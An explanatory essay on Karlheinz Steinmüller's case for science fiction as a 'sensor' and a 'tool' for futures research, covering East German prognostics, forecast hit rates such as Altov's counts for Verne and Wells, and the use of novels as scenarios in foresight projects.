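# Karlheinz Steinmüller on science fiction as a tool and sensor for foresight

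## Who is Karlheinz Steinmüller, and what does he mean by science fiction as tool and sensor?

Karlheinz Steinmüller (born 1950) is a German physicist, philosopher, science fiction author and futures researcher. Since the early 1990s he has argued that professional futures researchers should read science fiction, although he does not believe that its writers can foretell anything. He sees the genre as a sensor because its stories record what a society hopes for and fears from technology, and as a tool because researchers can take ideas and ready-made scenarios from it. He made the case most fully in 1995, in *Gestaltbare Zukünfte. Zukunftsforschung und Science Fiction* (roughly, "Futures That Can Be Shaped. Futures Research and Science Fiction"), his final report on a project at the Sekretariat für Zukunftsforschung (SFZ), a futures research institute in Gelsenkirchen, Germany.

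Steinmüller grew up and trained in East Germany. He took a diploma in theoretical solid-state physics in 1973 and then moved to philosophy at the Humboldt University in Berlin. His *Biographische Daten und Publikationen* dates his doctorate to 1977, while the English *Short CV* on his website gives 1976. His thesis was on the "machine theory of life", the view that an organism is a mechanism and that biology can explain it as one. From 1977 to 1982 he worked at the Central Institute for Cybernetics and Information Processes of the East German Academy of Sciences, where he built computer simulations of ecosystems, especially farmland. A modeller sets some assumptions, runs a program to calculate what follows, then changes an assumption and runs it again. An author who assumes an invention and works out its consequences (the what-if principle) does something similar, but without equations to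 check the reasoning.

In 1982 he became a freelance writer with his wife Angela Steinmüller, a mathematician who had worked in data processing. Their novel *Andymon*, about settlers who transform a distant planet and have to invent a society for it, came out that year. Neumann and Simon (2003), in *Vorwort zur Ausgabe von 2003*, rank the couple among the most important science fiction writers of East Germany, though Simon has also written books with them. Steinmüller joined the SFZ in 1991, the year after German reunification, and in 1997 he co-founded Z_punkt, a company that runs foresight projects for large firms and public authorities.

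Steinmüller has made a living from both writing science fiction and selling foresight, and few people know both crafts from the inside. He also has an obvious interest in concluding that science fiction is useful for foresight, which is a good reason to look for evidence from people who have no such interest.

### Five terms

*Futures research*, or foresight, is the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures to inform decisions. In a paper online since 2022, the IZT, a Berlin institute for futures studies and technology assessment, defines the medium term as roughly five to twenty years ahead and the long term as twenty to fifty. For example, a water company laying pipes this year that should still work in 2060 needs to know how dry the summers will be and how many people will live in the area. Nobody can answer these questions with a single number. According to *Scenarios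 for the 21st Century* (1999), the summary of a talk Steinmüller gave in Munich, futures research can neither predict nor plan the future, but it can give early warning and suggest courses of action.

*Technology assessment* is the study of the social, ecological and other consequences of a technology, ideally before many people use it. In 1993 Steinmüller edited a volume on cyberspace and its consequences, *Wirklichkeitsmaschinen* ("Reality Machines"). Someone assessing virtual reality then would have asked what long hours in artificial surroundings might do to users, while engineers could still change the equipment.

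A *scenario* describes in detail a possible future situation and the path that leads to it. *Deutschland neu denken* (2018), a book included in Steinmüller's list of publications, contains eight scenarios for Germany. They range from decline in a digitised world economy, through a country that shuts itself off from outside influence, to new ways of living and working together. They cannot all come true. Readers are meant to ask what would have to happen for each one to come about, and whether a decision made today would still look sensible in it.

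The *novum* is the invention, discovery or changed condition that sets a story's world apart from the reader's. In *Science-Fiction-Literatur als Zukunftsforschung*, a portrait of the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), Steinmüller retells a radio play that shows how much can follow from a single novum. Its novum is prostheses that can replace any part of a person, including the brain. A racing driver named Harry Johns has had so many accidents that the manufacturer has replaced first his body and then, bit by bit, his brain. Johns has not paid, so the company goes to court claiming to own him, and the court has to determine whether he is a man or a machine.

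A *wild card* is an unlikely event that would have very large effects if it happened. Steinmüller published a catalogue of 57 wild cards, with an introduction to the method. He describes the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, which he lived through, as a wild card, a scenario so improbable that very few people foresaw it.

### East Germany, where the future was official

East Germany, where Steinmüller began to write, officially held that it already knew how history would end. In *Futures Studies in the European Ex-socialist Countries*, Steinmüller describes how this discouraged open thinking about the future. If history followed the one line that Marx and Engels had drawn a century earlier, there was nothing to investigate and there were no alternatives to consider. In the 1950s popular books filled the gap, first translations from Russian and then East German titles such as Karl Böhm and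 Rolf Dörge's *Unsere Welt von morgen* ("Our World of Tomorrow", 1959). They described computers, automated factories, space travel and nuclear energy, and kept repeating that only socialism would bring plenty. The official word for the attitude readers should acquire was *Perspektivbewusstsein*, an awareness of the prospects of communism and of its superiority.

Cultural officials expected much the same of fiction, which was to teach science and give readers confidence in communism. So the novels of the 1950s and 1960s shared a bright and rather uniform picture of the future. Steinmüller sums up how they portrayed technology in a chapter title, "Communism = Soviet power + atomic power", which parodies Lenin's slogan about Soviet power and electrification.

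In the second half of the 1960s, the ruling party supplemented its propaganda with a science. It called this science *Prognostik* (prognostics) to distinguish it from Western "futurology", which party authors dismissed as bourgeois pseudo-science. Prognostics was supposed to rest on the objective laws of social development and work closely with economic planning. *Literatur als Prognostik* (literature as prognostics) extends the same demand to novelists, whose stories then have to illustrate a future that others have already decided.

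By Steinmüller's account, prognostics never had any real influence on planning, and its brief heyday was over by about 1972. Later the authorities classified studies whose findings the party leaders disliked, for instance on right-wing extremism among the young. Some official forecasts became grotesque. In 1984, six years before East Germany ceased to exist, the economist Erich Hanke announced that communism would arrive once every family earned about 5,000 marks a month, which he expected between 2020 and 2030.

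A sponsor who dictates which future fiction must portray learns nothing from reading it. When officials turned science fiction into an instrument of education, novelists had to display confidence and could not express doubt, so the officials could no longer use the genre to find out what people really expected. The harm came more from requiring every story to arrive at the same future than from using fiction for a purpose.

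Historians can still learn a good deal from the early East German novels, uniform as they are. Marxist-Leninist doctrine hardly ever described daily life under communism, and these novels were almost the only place where anybody filled in the details. Their authors also slipped in private and sometimes strange ideas of their own. Official pressure may not explain all of the uniformity, either. *Vorgriff auf das Lichte Morgen* (2023), Steinmüller's essay volume on the subject, points out that East German authors had little tradition to build on, because the older German science fiction of Hans Dominik had discredited itself by serving Nazi ideology.

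The uniformity did not last. The same volume surveys a literature of about 150 novels and more than a thousand stories over forty years, and the later ones include satire and open bitterness. In *Science Fiction Literature in East Germany* (2018), Sonja Fritzsche argues that authors used distant times and places as a subversive space, and that their futures often went beyond the party's official version. Many of them wanted to correct and improve East German communism, and they worked under the censorship and self-censorship that Steinmüller examines in *Looking Back at the Bright Tomorrow*. If Fritzsche is right, the genre recovered some of its value as a sensor while still under state supervision, at least for readers who knew how to allow for censorship.

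### The project in Gelsenkirchen

Steinmüller's task at the SFZ was to find out what futures research could learn from science fiction. In his portrait of Lem, he recalls a dream he had on 15 May 1992, soon after he started there. In the dream, he looked down from a satellite into Lem's opened skull and saw only an indistinct grey brain. After waking, he wondered whether this brain had some special sense for things to come.

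Lem, who had written a book on fantastic literature and futurology, was one of Steinmüller's chief authorities for the project. He was an awkward choice because he thought very little of futurologists. In 1992 he accused them of total amnesia, saying that they never went back to their earlier forecasts, all of which had failed, and simply wrote new ones because that was how they made their living.

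The project combined eight expert interviews, several case studies and a written survey. These methods suit a field in which hardly anyone had yet collected the arguments. Eight well-chosen people can raise most of the considerations, but they cannot show how widely others share a view. Steinmüller used the survey for that. The case studies tie the discussion to particular themes and works. However, interviews and questionnaires gather opinions about whether science fiction is useful. To measure the usefulness itself, researchers would have to give science fiction to one foresight team, withhold it from another, and compare what they produce.

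Not everyone in the profession welcomed the idea. In the paper that sets out those time horizons, the IZT distinguishes futures research from "pseudo-scientific activities" such as trend research, prophecy and science fiction. It says futures research must meet the ordinary standards of science, such as relevance and logical consistency. Yet the paper also lists people's ideas about the future, and the influence of those ideas on behaviour, among the proper subjects of the field, and science fiction is full of such ideas. The two statements are consistent if researchers treat science fiction as material to study rather than as a scientific method. The objection therefore doesn't apply to using science fiction as a sensor. It does apply to using it as a tool, because a scenario borrowed from a novel still has to pass every test that a researcher's own scenario would face.

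The argument has continued since then. In *Science-Fiction-Futurologien*, Grillmayr describes the relationship between futures research and speculative literature as full of tension. Technology assessors have also taken up the subject in one of their journals, where *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* introduces a special topic on science fiction and technology assessment.

### "Tool or sensor"

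The terms "tool" and "sensor" come from the title of a volume that Steinmüller edited in 1994 with Peter Schattschneider, an Austrian physicist who also writes science fiction: *Science Fiction – Werkzeug oder Sensor einer technisierten Welt?* ("Science Fiction: Tool or Sensor of a Technological World?"). The phrase "technological world" makes the question about a whole society that depends on technology, in which researchers are only one group. Such a society may use science fiction as a tool, to get used to machines or argue about them, and as a sensor, to notice how machines are affecting it sooner than it would through official channels.

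The 1995 report replaces the either-or choice with four functions, two for shaping the future and two for researching it.

The first shaping function is the *discourse function*. Science fiction is part of the public conversation about which futures people want, fear or think possible, whether or not anyone intends it to be. A film about human clones gives opponents and defenders of cloning shared images, and sometimes those become guiding images that direct what engineers try to build. The second function, *active use*, is deliberate. Someone chooses or commissions stories to get people to think about a particular future and act on it. A town uses fiction actively when it gives residents short stories about life there in thirty years and then asks them what they would change. The East German ministry that wanted its readers to be confident also used fiction this way.

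In research, science fiction has two functions. The first is the *indicator function*, in which the researcher reads the fiction of a period for evidence of its hopes, fears and images of the future, whether or not the inventions in it ever get built. Novels of the 1950s that depict abundant atomic energy, for example, show what their writers felt able, or obliged, to expect, even though they are poor guides to the energy supply of 2000. The second is *heuristic value*, which means that science fiction supplies ideas the researcher would otherwise have missed and must then examine by other means.

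"Sensor" closely matches the indicator function. "Tool" covers two quite different functions, active use to influence the public and heuristic value for the researcher's own imagination. The discourse function fits neither word well, because it operates without anyone deliberately using the stories. The functions can also interfere with each other. The more successfully a government or company uses stories to spread its preferred future, the less a researcher can learn from them about what people would have imagined on their own.

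Lem is Steinmüller's best example of science fiction's heuristic value. His non-fiction book *Summa technologiae* (1964) discusses virtual reality, telepresence, neurotechnology and genetic engineering under names Lem had to invent, such as "phantomatics" for virtual reality. Steinmüller is interested in how Lem arrived at these ideas, rather than in checking them against the present, and he compares the book with Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Clarke extrapolated from existing technology, in small steps or large ones, and dated the results, predicting mobile telephones around 1980 and immortality by 2100. Lem regarded this as a "balloon method" that merely inflates what already exists until it bursts. He took his own models mainly from nature, whose achievements he wanted engineers to match and surpass.

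## Can science fiction give early warning if it does not predict?

Steinmüller's claim that science fiction can serve as a sensor requires that stories pick up hopes and fears early. It doesn't depend on whether forecasts come true on time, which anyone can check for Clarke's because he put dates on them.

### How authors come to notice things early

The argument is that science fiction can give early warning because authors compete for readers. A novel set in 2090 has to sell to people who are alive now, and they will put it down if nothing in it concerns them. Authors therefore write about hopes and fears that their readers already have or can easily acquire. That alone would make science fiction only a record of current opinion, but readers of the genre also expect new ideas. Authors therefore have good reason to look for developments that rivals haven't used yet, and to work out how these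 would affect ordinary lives before most people have heard of them.

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) fits this account well. Drawing on a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, Wells imagined that the energy inside the atom would power industry and also be used in "atomic bombs" that destroy cities. He published this 31 years before Hiroshima. According to Metis Studies' *Science fiction and foresight* (2019), a paper from the Bundeswehr University Munich, most people in Wells's time associated radioactivity with medical and technological miracles, whereas people today are more likely to think of reactor accidents and nuclear war.

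But competition also rewards exaggeration, so science fiction used as a sensor will give many false alarms. A plague that kills nearly everyone makes a better plot than one that fills the hospitals for a winter. And when a novel sells well, other authors imitate it, so a wave of stories on one theme may reflect the publishing market more than public concerns.

Steinmüller's examples of early warning are nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and data surveillance. Novels about each are easy to find, but how early they seem depends on which novel one picks and what one compares it with. John Brunner's *The Sheep Look Up*, in which Americans have poisoned their air, water and food, appeared in 1972, ten years after Rachel Carson's non-fiction book *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a public issue. But in *The Space Merchants* (1953), by Frederik Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth, city dwellers already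 wear nose plugs against the soot, nine years before Carson's book.

Harry Harrison's *Make Room! Make Room!* (1966) describes an overpopulated New York of 35 million people in 1999. Its warning was early only relative to one wave of concern about overpopulation. The novel came out two years before the biologist Paul Ehrlich frightened a large public with *The Population Bomb*, but Thomas Malthus had already published his essay on population in 1798.

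Another problem is that a warning futures researchers find in science fiction may come partly from their own field. In Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a novel about data surveillance, a fugitive repeatedly changes his identity by altering his records in a national computer network. Brunner drew on *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller by the futurist Alvin Toffler.

### Why a warning is not a forecast

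Steinmüller considers it a mistake to read "early warning system" as a promise of prediction. Unlike a forecaster, a science fiction author doesn't estimate how likely an event is or roughly when it will happen. Hauptman and Steinmüller, in *Surprising Scenarios*, call the procedure a thought experiment, because the author assumes the novum without asking how probable it is. A date in a novel is usually part of the setting. Harrison needed a year close enough to worry readers in 1966, and 1999 worked, even though the real New York had about eight million inhabitants that year.

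Most authors would agree that science fiction does not predict the future. The *Prediction* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the idea that it is a literature of prediction the most widespread false belief about the genre. Hugo Gernsback was an exception. He wanted his magazines to paint an accurate picture of the future, but very few of the stories he published did so. John W. Campbell, as editor of *Astounding*, demanded more scientific plausibility from his writers, but plausibility falls well short of prediction because many plausible things never happen.

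The difference matters most for stories about disasters. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them. The novel failed as a prediction, but it is excellent evidence of what people feared in 1957, and would be just as good if the risk of war had been small. If novels like Shute's made governments more careful, judging them by whether their predictions came true would count that success as a failure.

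However, this defence makes the sensor claim suspiciously hard to refute. An author is credited with a warning if the disaster happens, and with recording a real fear or helping to prevent the worst if it doesn't. Evidence that science fiction authors take up fears later than journalists, scientists or the general public would count against the claim. To test it, a researcher therefore has to find out when each group took up a fear, but doesn't need to check whether the disaster happened.

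Anyone who wants warnings of particular events needs more than that, as Tom Clancy's thriller *Debt of Honor* (1994) illustrates. In the novel, a pilot flies an airliner into the US Capitol. Metis Studies credits Clancy with predicting the use of a passenger plane as a weapon seven years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. But an intelligence analyst who read the novel in 1994 had no reason to take its plot more seriously than those of other thrillers. The same paper points out that visions become predictions only after they have come true, and that the list of developments that never materialised is probably much longer.

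### Counting hits

Although Steinmüller rejects prediction as the standard, he reports striking hit rates from the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller, who wrote science fiction under the pen name Genrich Altov. Altov counted the forecasts in the works of Wells, Jules Verne and the Soviet author Alexander Belyaev (1884–1942) and judged how many had come true.

| Author | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
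|---|---|---|---|
| Belyaev | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Wells | 86 | 75 | 87% |
| Verne | 108 | about 60 | about 56% |

Altov regarded 14 of Verne's forecasts as clearly refuted, which leaves about 34 that had neither come true nor failed. Verne's success rate is 56 percent if these open cases count as misses and 81 percent (60 of 74) if they are excluded.

The figures depend just as much on how strict the judge is. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst whose findings The Wilson Quarterly summarised, judged that about 80 percent of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right and 60 percent "extremely accurate". But *Anticipations* is non-fiction in which Wells was trying to forecast, so its accuracy is weak evidence about his novels. The American futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent for his own predictions. The breakdown that Luu quotes in a review of futurists'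 records lists 115 of 147 as correct, which is 78 percent. Kurzweil's figure requires counting another twelve from a separate category.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a single forecast. In Verne's two novels about a journey to the Moon (1865 and 1870), three men take off from Florida, fly around the Moon and come down in the Pacific, much as American astronauts did a century later. However, Verne has them fired from a giant cannon, which would have killed them at once. A judge who scores the flight, launch site, crew size, splashdown and cannon separately finds four hits and one miss, while one who treats the whole plan as a single forecast finds only a miss. Belyaev's high score raises the same doubt. In his *Amphibian Man* (1928), a surgeon gives a boy a shark's gills, which came true as a forecast of organ transplants but not as a forecast of people breathing under water with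 gills.

Counts of this kind also leave out what authors failed to foresee. Altov could judge only what the three authors had written, so none of them scored lower for missing an important development such as the computer. The three are also not a representative sample of science fiction authors. People still read Verne and Wells partly because some of their inventions came true, while hundreds of their contemporaries who guessed badly are out of print.

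Later authors score lower. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky discusses a check of long-range predictions, many of which looked more than fifty years ahead, by three of the best-known American and British science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov got about half right, Clarke did about as well but with less impressive hits, and Robert Heinlein got about 35 percent right. Karnofsky thinks this record looks fine overall but admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score.

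Forecasts by people who were not writing fiction offer one benchmark. Steinmüller cites a study by the historian George Wise, who examined more than 1,500 technical forecasts. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans had made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Professional futurologists have done no better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they expected by the year 2000. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80 percent of those in computing and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 percent. An author's hit rate may therefore depend a good deal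 on which technologies the author wrote about.

Altov's 87 percent for Wells is far higher than Wise's figure, but the two aren't fairly comparable because Wise assessed a large, mixed body of forecasts, while Altov assessed three famous men by his own standards. To compare novelists with engineers, the same judges would have to grade both groups without knowing who had written what.

Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that specific expertise was not related to it at all. This removes one common reason for ignoring novelists, that they are amateurs. It does not make novelists good forecasters, since the experts weren't good either. In Wise's study, people also predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technological changes themselves. Most science fiction is about effects, so anyone who reads a novel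 as a forecast is relying on it for what forecasters get wrong most often.

Finally, science fiction authors help bring about some of their own hits. Engineers read science fiction, and Metis Studies mentions the flip phone, whose designers were inspired by the communicator in *Star Trek*. Steinmüller also wrote about this influence in an essay on science fiction as a source of guiding images, for a collection by Hauss, Ulrich and colleagues (2010). When a device appears first in a story and then in the shops, the author may have sensed a wish that many people already had, or may have created it.

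### Asking the professionals

For the written survey in the 1995 report, Steinmüller questioned people who work professionally with science fiction in Germany. Unlike most outsiders, they are well placed to say why authors choose certain themes, whether editors encourage or discourage warnings, and whether anyone in the business thinks of the work as forecasting. The first half of the sensor argument is about these questions.

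Their answers are much weaker evidence on whether the warnings come early. People who have spent their careers on a genre are likely to think well of it, and they remember the novels that turned out to be right. Opinions from people who use the warnings, such as planners in ministries and companies, would be a useful check, especially if they could name a decision they changed because of a story.

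### The trouble with examples

Steinmüller acknowledges that he has not backed his observations with statistics and that one can find examples in science fiction for almost any thesis. He leaves the question of whether the genre gives warning earlier than other arts to a comparative study.

A small calculation shows how serious the second admission is. Suppose a society might face 200 dangers, and authors write 1,000 stories, choosing one danger for each story at random. The chance that a given danger appears in none of the stories is (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. On average, all but one or two of the 200 dangers would appear in at least one story. Whichever danger then came about, a historian could almost always find an author who had written about it beforehand, although no author had sensed anything. East German authors alone published more than a thousand stories in forty years,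 and American authors published far more.

Evidence for the sensor claim would therefore be a change in how often stories about a danger appear, not a single early story. If authors are sensitive to new fears, such stories should become more common some years before the danger becomes a topic in newspapers, opinion polls and parliamentary debates, and if authors merely follow the news, the increase should come afterwards.

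A study along these lines would have to fix its list of themes before the reading began, and include fears that came to nothing as well as those that now look prophetic. It would then take all the science fiction of a period, or a random sample, and count how often each theme appears per year. Doing the same for crime novels, plays and films would answer Steinmüller's question about the other arts. The study would need to measure both how many years ahead science fiction was and how many of its warnings were false, since a ten-year lead is of little use to a ministry if forty-nine warnings in fifty are false.

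Some existing research covers parts of this. In *War Stars* (1988), which Metis Studies recommends to its readers, the cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin follows the idea of the superweapon through American military history and culture, from the first submarines to the missile defence plans of the 1980s. Keeping to one theme stops Franklin from picking a convenient example from each decade, but it cannot show how often authors raise false alarms. From 2017, a group led by the literary scholar Jürgen Wertheimer at the University of Tübingen, funded by the German defence ministry, tried something closer to a practical test. The group looked for signs of coming violence in the literature of regions in crisis and in how people there received it, for example which books won prizes and which ones the authorities banned. It studied literature in general rather than science fiction, but its method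 suggests an improvement on counting themes, because a public quarrel over a novel is evidence that other people share the author's fear.

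## How does science fiction serve as a laboratory and a source of scenarios?

A researcher who uses science fiction as a tool is interested in the invented futures themselves, because an author may have worked out a consequence that the researcher has overlooked. Such a future is more or less useful depending on how the author arrived at it.

### One assumption and its consequences

In *Beggars in Spain*, a novel from the early 1990s, the American author Nancy Kress assumes that geneticists can give parents a child who never needs to sleep. Such a child has about eight more hours a day to learn and, later, to work. The sleepless do better at school and then in business, other people resent and exclude them, and many of the sleepless retreat to a settlement of their own. Kress follows this partly through Leisha, who doesn't sleep, and her twin sister Alice, who does, so readers have to consider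 how a treatment that might seem a harmless private choice affects Alice.

Kress's novel follows the what-if principle. She assumes a novum, derives its consequences, and has characters live with them so that readers can judge whether they would want such a world. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), in *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight*, point out that scientists have to follow a method in their thought experiments, while novelists are guided by what makes a good story and look for the most dramatic or surprising outcome. A what-if story is therefore a poor guide to what usually follows an invention, but it is more useful for anticipating strange or terrible possibilities.

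The consequences worth looking for are often several steps away from the invention. According to a line usually credited to the American author Frederik Pohl, a good science fiction story "should be able to predict not the ...". (A footnote in *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* notes that Heinlein and Asimov also used the line, so its origin is uncertain.) An engineer in 1880 could have predicted the car by imagining an engine on a carriage, but to predict the traffic jam he would also have had to imagine that nearly everyone owns a car, that many owners use this freedom to move out of town, and that they all drive to work at the same hour.

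The IZT considers such higher-order consequences a proper subject of futures research. Technology assessors also look for them, and Steinmüller called science fiction "narrative technology assessment" in a 2016 essay.

Occasionally a science fiction writer works backwards and asks how a given situation could have come about. Hauptman and Steinmüller give the example of an economy that runs mainly on renewable resources. The writer has to work out what makes such an economy possible, and a government that wants one needs to know the same thing.

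### Franke's comparison with models

Herbert W. Franke (1927–2022), an Austrian physicist who also wrote science fiction, compared science fiction stories to scientific models. In his view, an author, like a modeller, leaves out most of reality, fixes a few conditions and observes what follows from them.

Steinmüller, who had built computer models of ecosystems, objects that the consequences in a story often look logical only afterwards. A model with no random element gives the same result whenever it is run with the same starting values, but two novelists who start from sleepless children will imagine different consequences. One might write about employers who hire only the sleepless, and another about a generation that falls ill at forty from damage the geneticists missed. Either book could convince its readers that the outcome was inevitable, because a competent novelist prepares each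 turn of the plot. The author may even have chosen the ending first and then invented the steps that lead to it.

If Steinmüller is right, a story can't show that an invention will have a certain effect, or even that it probably will. But it can refute the claim that nothing could go wrong by describing one believable path to disaster. Researchers could bring the method closer to an experiment by giving the same novum to several authors who work independently. A consequence that appeared in most of the stories would reflect one person's taste less, though it might still largely reflect the conventions of the genre.

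### What Leo Szilard took from a novel

Steinmüller cites the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard as an example of fiction informing a real decision. In 1932 Szilard read *The World Set Free*, the novel in which Wells imagined atomic bombs. A year later, as a refugee from Nazi Germany in London, he realized that an element whose atoms absorb one neutron and release two could sustain a chain reaction, which might be used in power stations and bombs. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explained afterwards that he knew what the idea would mean because he had read Wells.

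Wells had thought about what happens to cities and governments once states have atomic bombs. Szilard could draw on that thinking at a time when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, was calling the idea of power from atoms "moonshine". Szilard did not get his physics from the novel, which came out 18 years before James Chadwick discovered the neutron. Wells's bombs also work differently from real ones, exploding for weeks.

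The case shows that a novel can help someone recognise what a discovery means. It is weaker evidence that the novel changed what Szilard did. As a Jewish refugee from Hitler, Szilard already had enough reason to keep a possible weapon secret, and we know about Wells's influence only from Szilard's own recollections. The warning also happened to reach the one reader who was about to have the idea himself, and a ministry can't count on that when it gives novels to its staff.

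### Scenarios in novels and in foresight studies

Szilard had one novel in mind when making a single decision, but futures researchers usually want a whole scenario. In the 1995 report, Steinmüller asks how far novels can provide one. He names consistent reasoning, completeness, coherence and plausibility as the four criteria for a good scenario.

The water company that is laying pipes for 2060 can illustrate these criteria. Its scenario is consistent if each step in the reasoning follows from the one before. It is complete if it covers everything that strongly affects the demand for water, such as rainfall, population and farming. It is coherent if its parts fit together, so that a city doesn't lose half its inhabitants and run short of housing at the same time. It is plausible if people who know the region can believe it.

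Novels tend to be coherent, because an author has to keep a world consistent for several hundred pages and attentive readers notice contradictions. They are often incomplete, however. Hauptman and Steinmüller observe that authors frequently combine futuristic technology with traditional social orders. An emperor may rule the galaxy, for example, with no explanation of how he governs planets that are years apart. Authors will also sacrifice plausibility, and sometimes consistency, for a good story.

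Plausibility is a doubtful criterion for judging scenarios. Hauptman and Steinmüller argue that futurists often call a scenario plausible only because it agrees with the images of the future they already share. This leads to what they call "presentism", the habit of extending present conditions into the future. By this standard, the fall of the Berlin Wall would have seemed implausible in 1985.

Before applying any of these criteria, a researcher has to decide what the scenario in a novel is. A foresight scenario states outright what the client needs to know, whereas a novel describes what happens to a few people and readers infer the world around them. In Heinlein's *Beyond This Horizon* (1942) a door "dilated", and readers gather from this one word how doors work there and that nobody finds it remarkable. In older utopias, the residents explain everything to a visitor, such as the hero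 of Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), who falls asleep in 1887 and wakes up in 2000. In *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), Brunner sets invented advertisements and news items between the chapters.

A researcher who wants to use a novel as a scenario must first reconstruct the world it implies. If the author never mentions who grows the food, the researcher has to fill in that detail, which makes the scenario partly the researcher's own work.

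Hauptman and Steinmüller contrast the two kinds of work as follows:

| | Science fiction | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To entertain and stimulate thought | To provide orientation for action |
| Guiding questions | What is imaginable? Which consequences are most amazing or disastrous? | What is possible, likely or desirable? Which consequences are plausible? |
| Quality | Originality, compelling visions, style, convincing characters | Plausibility, coherence, realism, transparent methods |
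| Success | Readers' pleasure, sales | Satisfied clients, better decisions |

Foresight studies also avoid detail, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario contains five independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all five come true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A novel contains hundreds of details, so its exact future will practically never happen. This matters little to readers looking for ideas, and writing in detail makes authors think about how ordinary people would use or misuse a new device. Hauptman and Steinmüller suggest that this can give authors a more accurate view of people and technology than some futurists have, although they concede that most science fiction falls well short of this.

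Value judgements are harder to deal with. A foresight team has to state its judgements openly, but a novelist can portray a technology's only critic as a fool and leave readers with an opinion they never examined. Foresight teams also usually write several scenarios for clients to compare, while a novel typically offers a single world. A planner who borrows from one novel should therefore look for another that starts from a similar novum and ends differently.

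### Praise without use

In 1995, Steinmüller found that futures researchers praised science fiction but didn't use it, and that nobody had a method for finding the good ideas in it. Dennis Livingston had already recommended science fiction in the journal *Futures* in 1969 as a source of forecast material. In 2018, Hauptman and Steinmüller wrote that systematic searches of the genre for foresight were still rare.

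They mention a modest use that needs no search method. A workshop leader reads out a short passage from a story, or shows a few minutes of a film, to get participants used to the idea that things could be very different. Almost any good story will do, so the researcher learns nothing from the particular ideas in it.

In a more ambitious attempt, the European Space Agency commissioned a study, published in 2002, that collected technical ideas from science fiction, including new space suits and propulsion systems, space elevators, and asteroid mining. The study led to much debate between the agency's experts and the science fiction specialists, but Hauptman and Steinmüller assume none of the ideas directly influenced the agency's planning.

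The Phantastische Bibliothek in Wetzlar, a German library that specialises in science fiction and fantasy, offers idea searches as a service. A client names a topic, and people who know the collection look for stories about it. The service is a practical answer to Steinmüller's complaint, since a well-read librarian can find in days stories that a planner would never come across. It does less to address the lack of a method, because the results depend on what the searcher has read and remembers.

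The best evidence on what such searches yield comes from iKNOW, a project the European Commission funded from 2008 to 2011. Its team collected more than a thousand wild cards and "weak signals", small changes that may hint at a coming wild card. One wild card was an invisibility spray that people first buy for fun and armies later adopt. The team went through many science fiction books and invited authors to workshops. According to Hauptman and Steinmüller, the items from science fiction did not differ much in quality from those the team found elsewhere.

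That is a respectable result for a genre that the IZT lists alongside prophecy, but it is disappointing for anyone who hoped science fiction would be an especially rich source, since a novel takes much longer to read than an article. Hauptman and Steinmüller don't say how the team compared the items, so the finding is only rough.

Another result from iKNOW suggests that policymakers lacked preparation rather than ideas. The team asked experts how important each of 60 selected wild cards was and how well decision makers were prepared for it. The experts judged preparedness generally very low, and in many cases non-existent, even for wild cards they considered very important.

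Decision makers can't safely ignore all wild cards. If 60 independent wild cards each had a 1 percent chance of happening within a decade, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. Since decision makers can't prepare for every wild card, they need a way to choose among them. The futurist John Petersen proposed an index with seven factors, including how soon the event might come, how far its effects would reach and how fast they would spread. Experts can score an idea from a novel on this index like any other, so there is now a way to rank ideas after someone has found them, which is part of the method that Steinmüller found lacking in 1995.

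However, someone has to interpret an idea from a novel before anyone can rank it. Hauptman and Steinmüller suggest that Kress's sleepless people could be a nearly satirical exaggeration of the trend towards shorter sleep, an anticipation of human evolution, or a criticism of cognitive overload. A health ministry would draw different conclusions from each reading, and a researcher can easily pick the one that suits his existing opinion.

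*Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds*, the July 2026 introduction to the journal issue on science fiction and technology assessment, describes a scale by the political scientist Isabella Hermann, one of its authors. The scale runs from readings that treat an imagined future as a real possibility to readings that treat it as a comment on the present. In the second kind of reading, the dark cities of cyberpunk, a genre about powerful corporations and computer networks, represent unrestrained capitalism and are not proposals about how cities will look. A researcher who used such a novel as an urban scenario would be making a mistake that no later ranking could correct.

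The journal issue and Grillmayr's 2025 book-length study in comparative literature show that scholars now study the relationship between the two fields seriously. This scholarly interest is still different from planners using science fiction in their work, which Steinmüller had found missing.

### Writing the story to order

A foresight team can write its own fiction instead of searching existing works. Steinmüller did this for FESTOS, an EU project on possible security threats from emerging technologies. His scenario "At the flea market" is a very short story about a future in which everyday objects can repair themselves, until somebody finds a way to make them fall apart.

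The FESTOS team did most of its work before the writing began. It first looked for technologies at a very early stage of development, and asked which uses and abuses scientists were already discussing and which they had not yet considered. The team decided to concentrate on surprising malicious uses of technologies developed for good purposes. Experts then estimated when each technology would arrive, how easily criminals or terrorists could abuse it, how likely it was to become a threat and how severe the harm would be. Threats that were fairly unlikely but would do severe harm were candidates for wild cards.

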